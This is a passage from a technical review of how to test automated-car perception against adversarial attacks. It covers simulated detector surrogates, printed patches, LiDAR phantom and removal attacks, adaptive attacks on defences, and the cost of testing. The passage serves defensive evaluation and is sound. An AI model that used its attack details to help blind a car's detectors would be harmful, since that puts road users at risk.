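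2. **Record what the real detector does.** The researchers run the detector on full simulated LiDAR scans and match its boxes to the true vehicles. Each vehicle becomes a training example that records whether the detector found it and where it placed the box.
3. **Train a small network.** From the numbers in step 1, the network predicts the probability of detection and the distribution of the position error.
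4. **Test the planner.** In each new frame, the software draws a random result from these predictions for each vehicle and passes it to the planner. The planner steers and brakes, the simulator moves everything forward, and the process repeats.

In step 3, training maximises the sum, over all the examples, of

log p(found or missed | s) + 1[found] × log p(position | s)

where s is the vehicle's list of numbers. The second term counts only when the detector found the vehicle, since a missed vehicle has no box to compare. For a half-hidden van, the network might predict a 70% chance of detection and a typical position error of 30 centimetres. The planner would then receive the van in about seven frames out of ten, slightly out of place.

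Only step 2 requires running the detector on full scans. The developer can then reuse the surrogate to test many planners and scenes.

### The CARLA experiments

Sadeghi and colleagues built a surrogate that imitates the LiDAR detector PIXOR and compared it with three simpler substitutes. The first, a logistic regression, predicts only which vehicles PIXOR misses. The second never misses a vehicle but adds random errors to each vehicle's position and speed. The third gives the planner the true positions. In the first experiment, the automated car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car.

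| What the planner received | Hardest braking, share of maximum | When it occurred | Average distance from the car's path with PIXOR | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR's detections | 100% | 13.5 s | – | 1.644 s |
| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.40 m | 0.087 s |
| Logistic regression | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m | 0.083 s |
| Random errors | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m | 0.023 s |
| True positions | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m | 0.022 s |

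The car braked early and gently when it was given the true positions. PIXOR's missed detections delayed the braking, so the car had to brake as hard as it could. Only the neural surrogate reproduced this late, hard braking. Random position errors changed almost nothing, which suggests that a useful surrogate must above all predict missed detections.

PIXOR found only 48% of the vehicles within 50 metres in the test data, and the surrogate found 53%. The experiment shows that a surrogate can imitate a detector that misses about half of the vehicles. Imitating one that misses a vehicle once in 10,000 frames would be much harder, because the training data would contain very few misses.

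The second experiment used CenterPoint, a stronger detector, on a much larger set of city and motorway routes.

| Result | CenterPoint | Neural surrogate | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The surrogate came close to the right number of collisions, but the median time between them was about 50% too long. The planner hit 23 vehicles even when it had their true positions, so perception errors did not cause all the crashes. The training data came from routes in the same collection, so the surrogate might do worse on unfamiliar roads.

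The surrogate reduced PIXOR's time per frame by a factor of 19, which Sadeghi and colleagues round to 20. A 20-second test at 10 frames per second has 200 frames, so three million tests would take about 31 years with PIXOR and 20 months with the surrogate. Those times are for a single laptop processor, and detectors normally run on much faster graphics processors.

*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (Zhu and Feng, 2025) reports a smaller saving on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Its surrogate for CenterPoint, running in a simple traffic simulator, took 41 to 80 ms per simulation step. CARLA with the real detector took 115 to 213 ms, or 2.6 to 2.8 times as long. The surrogate used about 0.5 GB of graphics memory instead of 21 GB, so a developer could run many more simulations at once.

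### What the surrogate leaves out

Sadeghi and colleagues' surrogate cannot produce a false detection because it only predicts, for each real vehicle, whether the detector finds it. This explains why route completion in the table is higher with the surrogate than with CenterPoint, which sometimes misclassified street furniture as an obstacle and disrupted the planner.

A car tested this way would never brake for a phantom, so the test could not reveal half of the attacks in the ATLAS benchmark. Zhu and Feng also leave out false detections, on the grounds that they are rarer than misses. But false detections were still common in their nuScenes data, where CenterPoint averaged 2.65 false boxes and 3.30 missed vehicles per frame.

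The surrogate's inputs also don't record attacks. Suppose a plain van and a patterned van are the same size, stand in the same place and are equally visible. The surrogate receives the same inputs for both, so it predicts the same chance of detection, perhaps 95%, even if the pattern reduces the real detector's chance to 20%. The inputs also omit injected LiDAR points, so even a billion tests with this surrogate would reveal neither attack.

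### Adding attack variables

To include attacks, a developer would have to give the surrogate inputs that describe them. For a printed pattern, these could be the design, the share of the vehicle it covers, the viewing angle and the light. For a LiDAR attack, they could be the number of points added or removed, the width of the affected sector and the position of the phantom. A pattern has thousands of pixel values, too many for a small network, so the developer would probably have to give each known pattern a label. The surrogate then could not predict the effect of a new pattern.

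The training data would have to come from the real detector. Five patterns, ten distances, twelve angles and four lighting conditions make 2,400 combinations. With 100 frames of each, the detector would have to process 240,000 frames, which would take about 110 hours at PIXOR's speed. Doing this once is practical, but an attacker could design new patterns against every new version of the detector, so the developer would have to repeat the work after each update.

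The network would also need an output for false boxes on empty road and a way to make errors persist across frames. In the earlier braking example, a pattern that hid a van in each frame independently with 70% probability almost never hid it for 29 frames in a row. A surrogate that draws each frame independently also assumes this independence. If the pattern instead hid the van throughout 70% of approaches and never in the rest, the per-frame rate would be the same, but the car would crash far more often.

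Zhu and Feng simulated traffic lights that respond to vehicles detected by automated cars, and found that the pattern of missed detections affects delay even without an attack. With perfect detection, the average delay was 58 seconds. Random misses at CenterPoint's measured rates raised it to 64 seconds, and the surrogate's misses raised it to 77. A lorry can hide the same vehicles for many seconds, whereas random misses are intermittent.

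A search would also favor scenes in which the surrogate wrongly predicts a miss, because they look like successes. The developer should rerun the worst cases with the real detector, along with a random sample of the cases that passed, to check for failures the surrogate did not predict.

Another approach is to insert errors directly into the detector's output, without predicting which attack would cause them. The tool in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) can delete objects, add phantoms, shift positions and delay data. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) applied this approach to simple braking and cruise controllers. When the car ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, the automated car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controller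 treated the car ahead as a new object when it reappeared, which delayed braking further. Phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and most of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

The crash rates depend on the controllers used, and a planner that kept track of a car after the detector lost it would probably do better. Such tests can show which errors a planner tolerates, but the developer still has to measure whether a real pattern or laser can cause those errors.

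### Recorded data and closed-loop tests

Much of the research tests detectors on fixed sets of images. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents one such set, made with CARLA. It shows an Audi in normal paint and with three adversarial textures, from many distances and angles. An attack designer needs to know how a small change in the texture would change the image. CARLA cannot calculate this, so the researchers drew the car with a separate neural renderer that can, and pasted it into CARLA's background with matching light. The table gives the average precision for cars over the most varied part of the dataset.

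| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 65.4% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| FCA | 56.8% | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| DAS | 57.4% | 65.7% | 50.5% |
| ASA | 41.6% | 65.7% | 44.8% |

YOLOv6 lost the least, an average of 6.8 percentage points, and YOLOv3 lost the most, 13.4 points. The attacks' ranking changed with the scene. At a roundabout at noon, DAS reduced YOLOv6's score from 88.4% to 51.4%, while ASA reduced it only to 76.0%. In a left-turn scene at noon, YOLOv3 scored 42.2% with normal paint and 69.6% with DAS, so the attack seemed to help the detector. Developers should not rank detectors on a single scene.

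The researchers also conclude that weather made little difference, but YOLOv3's score for the normally painted car at the roundabout fell from 77.0% at noon to 39.0% at night.

When a detector is tested on a fixed set of images, the car cannot react to its detections. In a closed-loop test, one early detection makes the car slow down, which gives the detector more frames before a collision. An unnecessary stop can also put the car in a position that no recording contains. Tests on fixed images take little compute and are repeatable, so they suit a first comparison of detectors, but they cannot show whether the car would crash.

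In *PASS*, Hu, Shen and colleagues surveyed 23 studies of attacks on camera detection and found that 20 had tested only the attacked component. Their platform, also called PASS, connects driving systems such as Apollo, Autoware and openpilot to the SVL simulator. Researchers can add their own attacks and defences and measure collisions, traffic violations and delays in the same scenes. The shared scenes matter because a different speed or braking distance can reverse a result.

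Hu and colleagues used PASS in public competitions, including one where teams designed a patch for the side of a truck to make an automated car crash into it. One patch hid the truck in more than 60% of frames, but the tracker filled in the missing detections and the car did not crash. Only a few patches hid the truck for long enough to cause a collision. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo in the same simulator with models of camera, LiDAR and combined perception errors, and also found limitations in the usual detection metrics.

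A test on a real car can be open-loop. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove an Audi Q8 through three junctions while models predicted its path from live sensor data, but the predictions did not control the car. The attack altered each of the 97 numbers that the models received, such as the car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, by up to 0.05, which is 5 centimetres for a position in metres.

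Without an attack, the predicted final position was off by less than 10 centimetres. A one-step attack raised the error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and a ten-step attack to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres. Small errors in a detector's output can therefore cause large errors later in the system, at least when an attacker chooses all of them together. However, the study did not attack a detector, and an attacker at the roadside could not set 97 numbers independently. The study also cannot show whether the car would have left its lane, because a driving system would have corrected its path as new data arrived.

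| Test | What the attack changes | Can the car react? | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA texture benchmark | The vehicle's paint | No | Average precision |
| Mohan and colleagues' real car | The path models' inputs | No | Error in the predicted path |
| PASS | Objects, sensor data or models | Yes | Collisions and violations |
| Sadeghi and colleagues' surrogate | Nothing | Yes | Braking and collisions |

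A developer can use fixed images to find the patterns and distances that cause missed detections, then run the most dangerous ones in a closed loop with the real detector, tracker and planner. The developer still needs track tests to check whether the closed-loop result holds on the road.

### Adaptive attacks

All these tests can overstate a defence's strength if the attacks are older than the defence. Let f be the detector and g a defence that cleans each image first. An old attack maximises the undefended detector's loss, L(f(x + d), y), and the tester then measures how well the resulting change works against f(g(x + d)). An adaptive attacker solves the problem that the car actually presents:

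maximise L(f(g(x + d)), y) over all d in D

Suppose an attacker can choose between a pattern with fine detail and one with large shapes, and the defence blurs the image.

| Pattern | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | 90% | 10% |
| Large shapes | 70% | 60% |

An attacker who does not know that the defence blurs the image chooses fine detail, so the defence seems to reduce the success rate from 90% to 10%. But an attacker who knows about the blur chooses large shapes and succeeds 60% of the time. The success rate of an attack that was not designed for the defence is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

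The difference can be large. Of the defences described earlier, AARD lost almost all its protection against a stronger attack, and CARLO failed to detect most frustum attacks.

The CARLA texture benchmark has the same weakness. Its creators suggest that attack methods may be approaching a limit, partly because the three textures had similar effects in some scenes. A longer account, *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that they optimised each texture in a single pass through the data, with very small steps. More optimisation might have produced stronger textures, so the results are poor evidence of a limit.

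A failed adaptive attack can also mean that the attack was badly designed. Testers can check for this in several ways:

- **No defence:** The attack should work well against the undefended detector. The adaptive patch designed against ten of AdROD's detectors failed this check.
- **More steps:** An attack with more steps should do at least as much damage. In Mohan and colleagues' tests, the one-step attack caused less than half the final error of the ten-step attack, so a tester who used only one step would have greatly underestimated the danger.
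- **A larger change:** Success should rise as the tester allows larger patches or more false points. If it doesn't, the search is probably getting stuck.
- **More knowledge:** An attacker who has the detector's weights should do at least as well as one who has to guess them.

The attack should also target the whole driving system. If a tracker fills in short gaps in detection, testers should maximise the longest run of missed detections near the braking point, rather than the share of frames in which the vehicle is missed. If the defence makes random choices, they should optimise the attack's average effect over many of those choices, because the attacker cannot predict a particular one.

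Developers are poorly placed to run this test alone, since they may miss the same weakness in testing that they missed in design. An open competition like the one on PASS brings in attackers with different ideas and a reason to succeed. The report on a defence should state what the attackers knew, how many attempts and how much computing time they had, and which version of the software they attacked.

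## How the requirements interact

A developer cannot meet the four requirements one at a time. For example, a more robust network may be too slow for the car, and compressing it to speed it up produces a different detector that needs new tests.

### Simulated labels and the realism gap

A simulator sets the position of every vehicle, so it can produce exact labels with almost no extra work. By the earlier estimate, people need 10,000 hours to label 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, so a million scenes would take them 10 million hours. Only simulation can supply labels on that scale, but the detector also learns any errors in the simulated images and point clouds.

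Adversarial training can add to the problem, because its inner step searches only the patterns the simulator can render. If the renderer allows colours no printer can reproduce, the detector trains partly on attacks nobody could carry out. If the renderer leaves out headlight glare, training omits attacks that depend on it. Adding more scenes from the same simulator fixes neither fault. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, 1,600 real scans improved a model trained on 100,000 simulated ones. That result covers only ordinary vehicles, but it suggests spending the labelling budget on a small real set that includes staged attacks.

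### Larger networks and the time budget

Adversarial training does not slow the finished detector if the network stays the same size, but the most robust networks tend to be large. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Xie and colleagues also found that larger versions of camera detectors tended to be more robust.

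In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors against patches and found that doubling the patch size made the detectors much less robust. They guess that the network's capacity was too small, or that the larger patches hid too much of each object. This does not prove that a robust detector has to be large. A direct test would apply the same adversarial training to several sizes of one detector.

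The delay from using a larger network is easier to calculate. The computation in a typical image network grows with the number of layers and with the square of their width, so doubling both makes it take about eight times as long. A detector that took 40 ms per frame would then take 320 ms. In the earlier example of a dry road at 100 km/h, the extra 280 ms lengthens the stopping distance from 72.6 to 80.4 metres, and the computer finishes only about three frames per second. The car can then go without a detection for about 0.7 seconds, or two frames, compared with almost a second, or nine frames, with the original network. The larger network is worth using only if it shortens the runs of misses by more than this difference.

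### Compression

Developers often compress a trained network to make it faster. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, and pruning removes some of its weights. Either can increase or reduce the network's robustness.

Suppose a quantised network rounds an internal value to the nearest 0.1. If an attack raises the value from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the attack has no effect. If it raises the value to 0.56, the result rounds to 0.6, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.1. This fits the results in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (Gorsline, Smith and Merkel, 2021), where quantisation helped or hurt against simple attacks depending on their strength. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites similar work in which quantised networks resisted small changes better and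 large ones worse. A printed patch makes large changes, and *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that patches still transfer well between quantised networks.

Rounding can also make a network look more robust than it is. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change a rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information about how to alter the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by designing the pattern on the uncompressed network.

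Published studies disagree about how quantisation affects robustness. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the disagreement to whether, and at which stage of quantisation, researchers trained for robustness. The evidence on pruning is also mixed. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reviews work in which researchers suspected that pruning reduces a network's capacity and therefore its robustness, but also reports that heavily pruned networks can be considerably robust. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

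A developer has to test the compressed network that will run in the car against attacks designed on that network and on the uncompressed one.

### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, cites Tsipras and colleagues on this trade-off.

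Suppose a model has to tell vehicles from background using one strong cue and 400 weak ones. The strong cue, such as overall shape, is right 90% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it. The weak cues, such as fine details of texture, each average +0.2 for vehicles and −0.2 for background, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging all 400 reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, so the average gives the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. But an attacker who can lower each weak cue by 0.4 moves a vehicle's average from +0.2 to −0.2, so a model that relies on the average misses almost every attacked vehicle. A model that uses only shape is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

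No model can do well on both measures here. Suppose it makes at most 1% errors on ordinary background. Shape is misleading in 10% of background scenes, so the model has to get at least nine-tenths of those right, which it can do only by trusting the weak cues over the shape. An attacked vehicle with the right shape produces the same kind of data as one of those scenes, so the model usually calls it background too. In general, if the strong cue is right with probability p and the ordinary error rate is δ, then

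accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × δ

With p at 0.9 and δ at 1%, the model finds at most 9% of attacked vehicles.

Others reply that this limit applies only if the attack can make a vehicle's data match background data. Suppose every vehicle image differs from every background image by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make. A rule that gives each image the label of the nearest possible unaltered image then classifies every ordinary and attacked image correctly. People still recognise a van with a pattern on it, which suggests that the pattern leaves enough evidence to identify the vehicle. On this view, models lose accuracy because they have too little data or unsuitable training. Carmon and colleagues' gains from unlabelled images support this explanation.

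The theoretical limit applies to some LiDAR attacks. If an attacker copies a real car's points perfectly, a detector with only that scan cannot accept the real car and reject the phantom. If a laser removes every point in a sector, nothing in the scan distinguishes a hidden van from a surface that returned no echo. Better training cannot solve either problem, but another sensor or an earlier frame might. This limit may partly explain why the detectors in ATLAS that resisted removal better also accepted more phantoms.

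Making classifiers robust to small image changes has a clear drawback in practice, but its size varies widely. The table gives Bunzel's averages. The last column compares each robust classifier with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

| Test images and limit on the attack | Models | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
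| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness steps per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

Only two of the robust classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons use a figure for a related design because nobody had published one for the exact design. The averages describe what researchers have achieved so far, not what is possible, and Bunzel notes that the gap has narrowed over time.

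Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary data less when the task is easier. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and its models lost more than twice as much accuracy under the same limit. The detectors in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* only have to tell real faces from fake ones. They scored 95.4 on ordinary data before adversarial training and between 94.3 and 95.5 after it, where guessing would score 50.

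Object detectors also face the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, as Zhang and Wang noted in 2019. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) presents RobustDet, a design meant to achieve both, and reports good results on each. When *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applied RobustDet to Faster R-CNN, the detector became more robust, but its mAP on ordinary images was "not high". The paper suggests that better training settings could improve both.

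Other results also suggest that much of the accuracy loss on ordinary images comes from training. In the backbone experiments by Li and colleagues, an adversarially trained backbone recovered about half of the average precision lost on ordinary images, without any change to the detector's structure. Developers can also choose how much accuracy to give up. *IPG* (2025) describes patch training that leaves half of the images unaltered to protect ordinary accuracy. *FrameShield* reports that TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary accuracy and robustness, slightly raised the former but noticeably lowered the latter.

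Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose robust training raises the chance of a crash in an ordinary encounter with a van from one in a million to two in a million, but lowers it from 50% to 10% when someone attacks. If q is the share of encounters with an attack, the robust detector causes fewer crashes when

0.4 × q > 0.000001 × (1 − q)

This holds if more than about one encounter in 400,000 involves an attack. Nobody knows the real share, and it could rise quickly once a working attack pattern becomes public.

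### The cost of testing everything together

Testing a detector in one million simulated 20-second scenarios at 10 frames per second would require processing 200 million frames. If the detector takes 40 ms per frame on a graphics processor (GPU), the test would take about 2,200 GPU-hours.

Any defence that runs in the car also has to run in the test, because it changes what the planner receives. The table applies the slowdowns that Wu and colleagues measured for two defences. The attack search takes 100 steps on every frame, and each step needs three times as much computation as ordinary detection because the software also has to calculate gradients.

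| Test of one million scenarios | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Surrogate that is 20 times as fast as the detector | 110 |
| Detector alone | 2,200 |
| Detector with AdROD in continuous mode | 29,000 |
| Detector with ObjectSeeker | 215,000 |
| Attack search against the detector alone | 670,000 |

On a thousand GPUs, the plain test would take a little over two hours and the attack search would take four weeks. An adaptive search against AdROD would take about 13 times as long as the attack search.

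Masking defences show how a developer can exchange testing time for accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a certified defence for image classifiers that, like ObjectSeeker, masks different parts of the image in turn. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule for the size of the masks:

m = p + s − 1

Each mask must be m = p + s − 1 pixels wide, where p is the width of the largest patch and s is the distance between neighbouring masks, both in pixels. For a 640 × 640 image and a 64-pixel patch, masks 64 pixels apart must be 127 pixels wide, and the defence needs 100 of them. If the masks are 128 pixels apart, they must be 191 pixels wide, but 25 are enough. The wider spacing cuts the first round of predictions by three-quarters, both in the car and in every test. However, each mask then hides 9% of the image instead of 4%, so it is more likely to hide a whole distant van.

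Realistic rendering adds to the GPU time. If the simulator needs 200 ms of GPU time to draw one frame for all the car's cameras, a million scenarios take another 11,000 GPU-hours, five times as much as detection. A faster detector does not shorten rendering. Using a surrogate reduces rendering time because it needs no detailed images, but for the same reason it cannot be used for the attack search.

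An attacker needs much less computation than a defender. Searching for an attack pattern in one scenario takes 200 frames × 100 steps × 120 ms, or 40 minutes on one GPU. Meyers also found that the time needed to generate attacks often grows only linearly with problem size, which gives attackers an advantage.

### A staged plan

An attack search takes 300 times as much computation as a plain run, so the developer has to choose which scenarios to search. Choosing those where the fewest missed frames would cause a collision is better than relying on the surrogate's predicted misses, which do not account for attacks. The braking formula gives the number of frames for every scenario from the speeds and distances, whatever causes the misses. For phantoms, the developer can rank scenarios by how closely another vehicle follows.

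The following plan is an illustration, and the numbers of scenarios are assumptions.

| Stage | What the developer runs | GPU-hours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The surrogate on all 1,000,000 scenarios, then the real detector on the 10,000 with the least margin and 10,000 random ones | 155 | Scenes that become dangerous only under attack, and detector errors that the surrogate has not learned |
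| Attack search | Attacks on the real detector in the 1,000 scenarios with the least margin and 1,000 random ones | 1,330 | Kinds of attack that the developer left out, patterns that the search fails to find, and effects that the renderer gets wrong |
| Physical tests | 60 approaches on a track for each of the most dangerous attacks | – | Weather, speeds and roads that the track cannot reproduce, and failure rates below about 5% |

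The two simulated stages take about 1,500 GPU-hours, less than one plain run of the detector over every scenario. They take about 18,000 GPU-hours if AdROD's continuous mode is on whenever the real detector runs. Neither figure includes rendering.

The random scenarios guard against mistakes in the ranking, but only common ones. If one scenario in 1,000 has a weakness that the ranking overlooks, 1,000 random scenarios have a 63% chance of including at least one such case. If the weakness affects one in 10,000, the chance is only about 10%.

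The results of each stage should also change the others. If a pattern works on the track but failed in simulation, the developer has to correct the renderer and repeat the search. If the track tests reveal a kind of attack that the search left out, the developer has to add it to the search and the training data. After any change to the detector, including compression, the developer has to repeat all three stages but can reuse the scenarios.

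### One score for several requirements

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 237 papers and derived four requirements for defences in autonomous systems:

- **Real-time response:** The defence detects and counters an attack soon enough to protect decisions that affect safety.
- **Adaptability:** It works against new attacks without complete retraining.
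- **Interpretability:** People can understand its output and act on it.
- **Resource efficiency:** It runs on the limited computing power and energy of a vehicle or robot.

They rate each from 0 to 1 and combine the ratings into the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score (AS-ADS):

AS-ADS = 5 × (R + A + I + E) / 4

The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 5, though the formula allows 0. It scores 30 defences and concludes that only a minority come close to being balanced and ready for use.

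The four requirements are sensible, but averaging their ratings lets a strength in one make up for failure in another. An interpretable output may help an investigator after a crash, for example, but it does not make the car brake sooner. A defence with a real-time rating of 0 and full marks for the rest scores 3.75. The patch-masking defence SAC has the same score, which the main table rounds up to 4. SAC's listed time is 143 ms per image, so it would miss a 100 ms deadline on every frame.

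The individual ratings also hide important differences. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give SAC a real-time rating of 0.5, the same as a defence that takes 33 ms. They give it full marks for adaptability, but in Wu and colleagues' tests it did not reduce the success of the RP2 attack on stop signs. PatchCleanser scores 4.375 even though it protects classifiers, which do not output bounding boxes. PAD is the only defence with a perfect 5, although it mistook people for patches. The score does not penalise that mistake because it has no separate rating for accuracy on ordinary images.

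Setting a separate limit for each requirement avoids the problem. The developer rejects any defence that breaks a limit on missed frames, phantom braking, worst-case delay or ordinary accuracy, and uses a combined score only to rank those that remain. These limits require measurements in milliseconds and frames. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues recommend that researchers report running time, memory use and accuracy on standard data and attacks. All the measurements must come from the same version of the software, running on the car's own computer. Otherwise a developer could take the robustness figure from a large network and the speed from its compressed copy, even if neither network meets both limits.
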